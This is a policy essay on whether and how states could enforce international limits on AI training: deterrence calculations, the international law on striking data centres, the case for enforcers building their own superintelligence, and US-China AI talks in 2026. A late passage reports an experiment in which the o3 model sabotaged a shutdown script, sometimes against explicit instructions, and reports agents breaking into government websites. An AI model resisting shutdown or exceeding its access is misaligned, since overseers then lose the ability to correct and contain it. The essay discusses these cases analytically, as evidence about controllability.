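If attacking a data centre carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war and had an even chance of success, a leader who put the chance of disaster from AI training at 1 per cent would not attack, while one who put it at 50 per cent would think it reckless not to. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about military matters can disagree completely about whether to attack data centres.

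The result also depends on what counts as a disaster. Someone who fears human extinction may consider it ten times worse than a nuclear war that leaves survivors. The 10 per cent in the second row then falls to 1 per cent, and the last row becomes possible, at 20 per cent. This is close to Yudkowsky's reasoning. A government that fears only coming second has more to lose by fighting. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, particularly since the United States suggested in a 2018 policy document that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

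Leaders may also be unsure whether a rival is close to a decisive advantage. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States, and thought the gap might never become decisive. If it never does, a government enforcing the limit would be risking war to prevent an advantage that its rival was not about to get.

The violator has to judge other states' fear from the outside. It probably thinks its own project is safe, or it would not be running it, so it may find it hard to believe that they are frightened enough to fight. Those states could make their fear more believable by stopping their own companies' largest training runs, which would be a large sacrifice. A government that threatened war over a foreign data centre while letting its own companies race ahead would look as if it just wanted to win.

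### What international law allows

Lawyers had begun to address AI's dangers more urgently by autumn 2026. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international efforts to regulate AI in response to warnings from the heads of technology companies. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama. In October, the blog post *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (Future of Citizenship, 2026) addressed the narrower question of how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI.

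Existing international rules were not written for AI, but they give a state few legal grounds for enforcing a training limit by force. The UN Charter allows a state to use force against another only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The United States or China would veto that approval if it were the target.

That leaves self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many lawyers accept that a state may act first if an attack is imminent. They often cite a test that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out in 1841, after British forces had destroyed a rebel supply ship, the *Caroline*, in American waters. Under that test, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce something dangerous in nine months'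 time falls far short of this standard. The Security Council condemned Israel's attack on Osirak in 1981, when the feared weapon was years away.

If the danger is real, however, a state that waits until it is imminent in Webster's sense may be too late to stop it. Some governments, including the United States in 2002, have argued for a looser test when the weapon is destructive enough. Most have resisted this, because a state could use the looser test to justify almost any attack on a rival.

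Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could itself be an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to shift as more governments understand the danger. It may, but companies in many countries now train large models openly and legally, and an enforcer could hardly claim that they had all been preparing for war.

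A treaty could improve the enforcer's legal position, since a state can consent to the use of force on its own territory. By signing something like the MIRI draft, the United States and China would consent in advance to attacks on their illegal data centres. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent remains valid if the government objects just before an attack. The ban on aggressive force is also one of the few rules that states cannot set aside by treaty, so a court might refuse to recognise a very broad permission.

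Some milder measures are easier to defend legally. A state may refuse to sell chips unless it has promised to sell them, and international law doesn't generally prohibit spying. Cyberattacks fall between these measures and military strikes. Many governments consider a cyberattack a use of force if it does as much physical damage as a bomb, so corrupting a training run is easier to defend than burning down the data center.

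An enforcer with a lawful reason to fight would still have to choose lawful targets. A data centre that serves hospitals and banks is normally civilian property. The enforcer could treat it as a military target only if it made an effective contribution to military action and destroying it gave the enforcer a definite military advantage. The enforcer would also have to weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians.

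### Would enforcers need AI as strong as the violator's?

The enforcement measures discussed so far require spies, saboteurs and perhaps bombers, but not superintelligence. The case for the enforcer having its own superintelligence is stronger if those measures fail. If a state finished a superintelligent system and could control it, an embargo or an air force might be useless against whatever the system invented next. People once had the same worry about a single hidden atomic bomb. It leads some to conclude that law-abiding states should have the strongest AI themselves.

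States could share the most advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop it, and whose members would ban everyone else in the world from doing so. This resembles the international police force that David Davies proposed.

Others would rather keep the lead in AI for one country and its allies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants a treaty so that it can cheat. They say American courts and agencies would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies did not. China would also gain, they argue, from any rule that slowed everyone equally, because it is behind. They compare the cheating they expect with German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations in the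 Cold War.

They consider verification nearly impossible because the same model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a cyberattack within hours. In a section they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, the article adds that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one." They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its adversaries chips, software, cloud services and skilled people.

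An American company that broke a treaty limit could expect leaks, lawsuits and hearings in Congress, while a Chinese company acting on the party's orders could not. This difference is a reason to demand inspections before signing, as most proposals do, but it does not show that inspections would fail. To check a limit on training compute, inspectors have to know how many chips there are and whether they are training something large. That is difficult, but it does not require knowing whether a model will write briefs or cyberattacks.

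China could also doubt American promises, given how the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer are themselves an attempt to enforce a limit on China without its agreement. They cite estimates that Western control of the main inputs could last five to ten years, but they also list leaks. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips, and reporters found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services. If export controls leak this much, they need many of the same tools as a treaty, such as tracking chips and checking who rents them.

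The case against the enforcers building a superintelligence is that it might be no safer than anyone else's. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June 2026, argues that, unlike a warhead, which does nothing until someone fires it, a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, and that nobody knows how to make sure people could control it. An authorised project would then create the danger that the ban was meant to prevent, even if the people running it strictly obeyed the law.

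Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any such project has a 20 per cent chance of escaping control, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that a state will build one despite a ban. If nobody else builds one, there is a 2 per cent chance of a system out of control and an 8 per cent chance of one under the violator's command. If law-abiding states build their own to be safe, they remove the 8 per cent risk of domination but raise the chance of losing control from 2 per cent to at least 20 per cent, whether or not anyone cheats.

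If the chance of losing control is 1 per cent, the balance shifts towards an authorised project. The ban alone leaves a 9.9 per cent chance that the violator dominates, and an authorised project could remove most of that risk while adding about 1 percentage point to the risk of losing control. Much of the disagreement about whether enforcers need AI as capable as the violator's is therefore about whether anyone can control such AI.

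Dodge and Hochberg provide some evidence for the pessimists. They cite a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. These were artificial tests of a model that is now old. More recently, OpenAI's agents broke into American and Australian government websites, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* recounts. This evidence weakens the case for building a superintelligence as a safeguard, though it doesn't prove that one would be uncontrollable.

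A lead might not help in a crisis either. Suppose the authorised project stops six months short of superintelligence, and a violator nine months away works in secret for two months before the enforcers discover it. The violator then needs seven more months. The enforcers could finish a month earlier, but only by rushing to build a system they had decided was too dangerous.

Enforcers could use permitted models far less capable than this to search satellite images for hidden data centres, and to find weaknesses in their own power grids before a violator does. Neither job requires the strongest model in the world, though defending the grids would be harder if the violator had a much stronger model than the enforcers.

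Another approach is to make a violator's lead less valuable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that the country would be less afraid of an attack or of a rival getting ahead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, suggests combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Better-protected nuclear forces would help too, since a state that can still retaliate is hard to dominate. In the earlier penalty model, making the lead less valuable lowers G, the gain from a violation, so a smaller penalty will deter it. The approach works only if a superintelligent system cannot overcome the protection.

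Stealing the violator's model might also restore the balance. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely have stolen leading American models when they wrote. Theft is a fairly good remedy for a government that fears domination, but it doesn't help one that fears losing control of AI, because it creates a second model that could escape control.

### What the United States and China have agreed

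The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit training. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses the term "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

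Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described US aims for the talks on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them. The details of the warning channel were still unsettled when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Veja reported that officials were due to work them out in the following days.

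The meeting produced one new commitment. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The commitment covers how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop either country from training a more powerful model.

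Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, Xinhua reported. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). After saying this, Trump would find it hard to convince China that he would go to war over a training run.

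By late November neither government had publicly proposed a penalty for dangerous AI development, and there was no limit for a penalty to enforce. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips, which China wants, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that it would continue to do so (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China now faces these restrictions however carefully its companies behave, so the restrictions give it no reason to accept a limit. They could become a sanction if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections and threatened to restore them after a violation. But the chips China bought in the meantime would make a violation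 easier.
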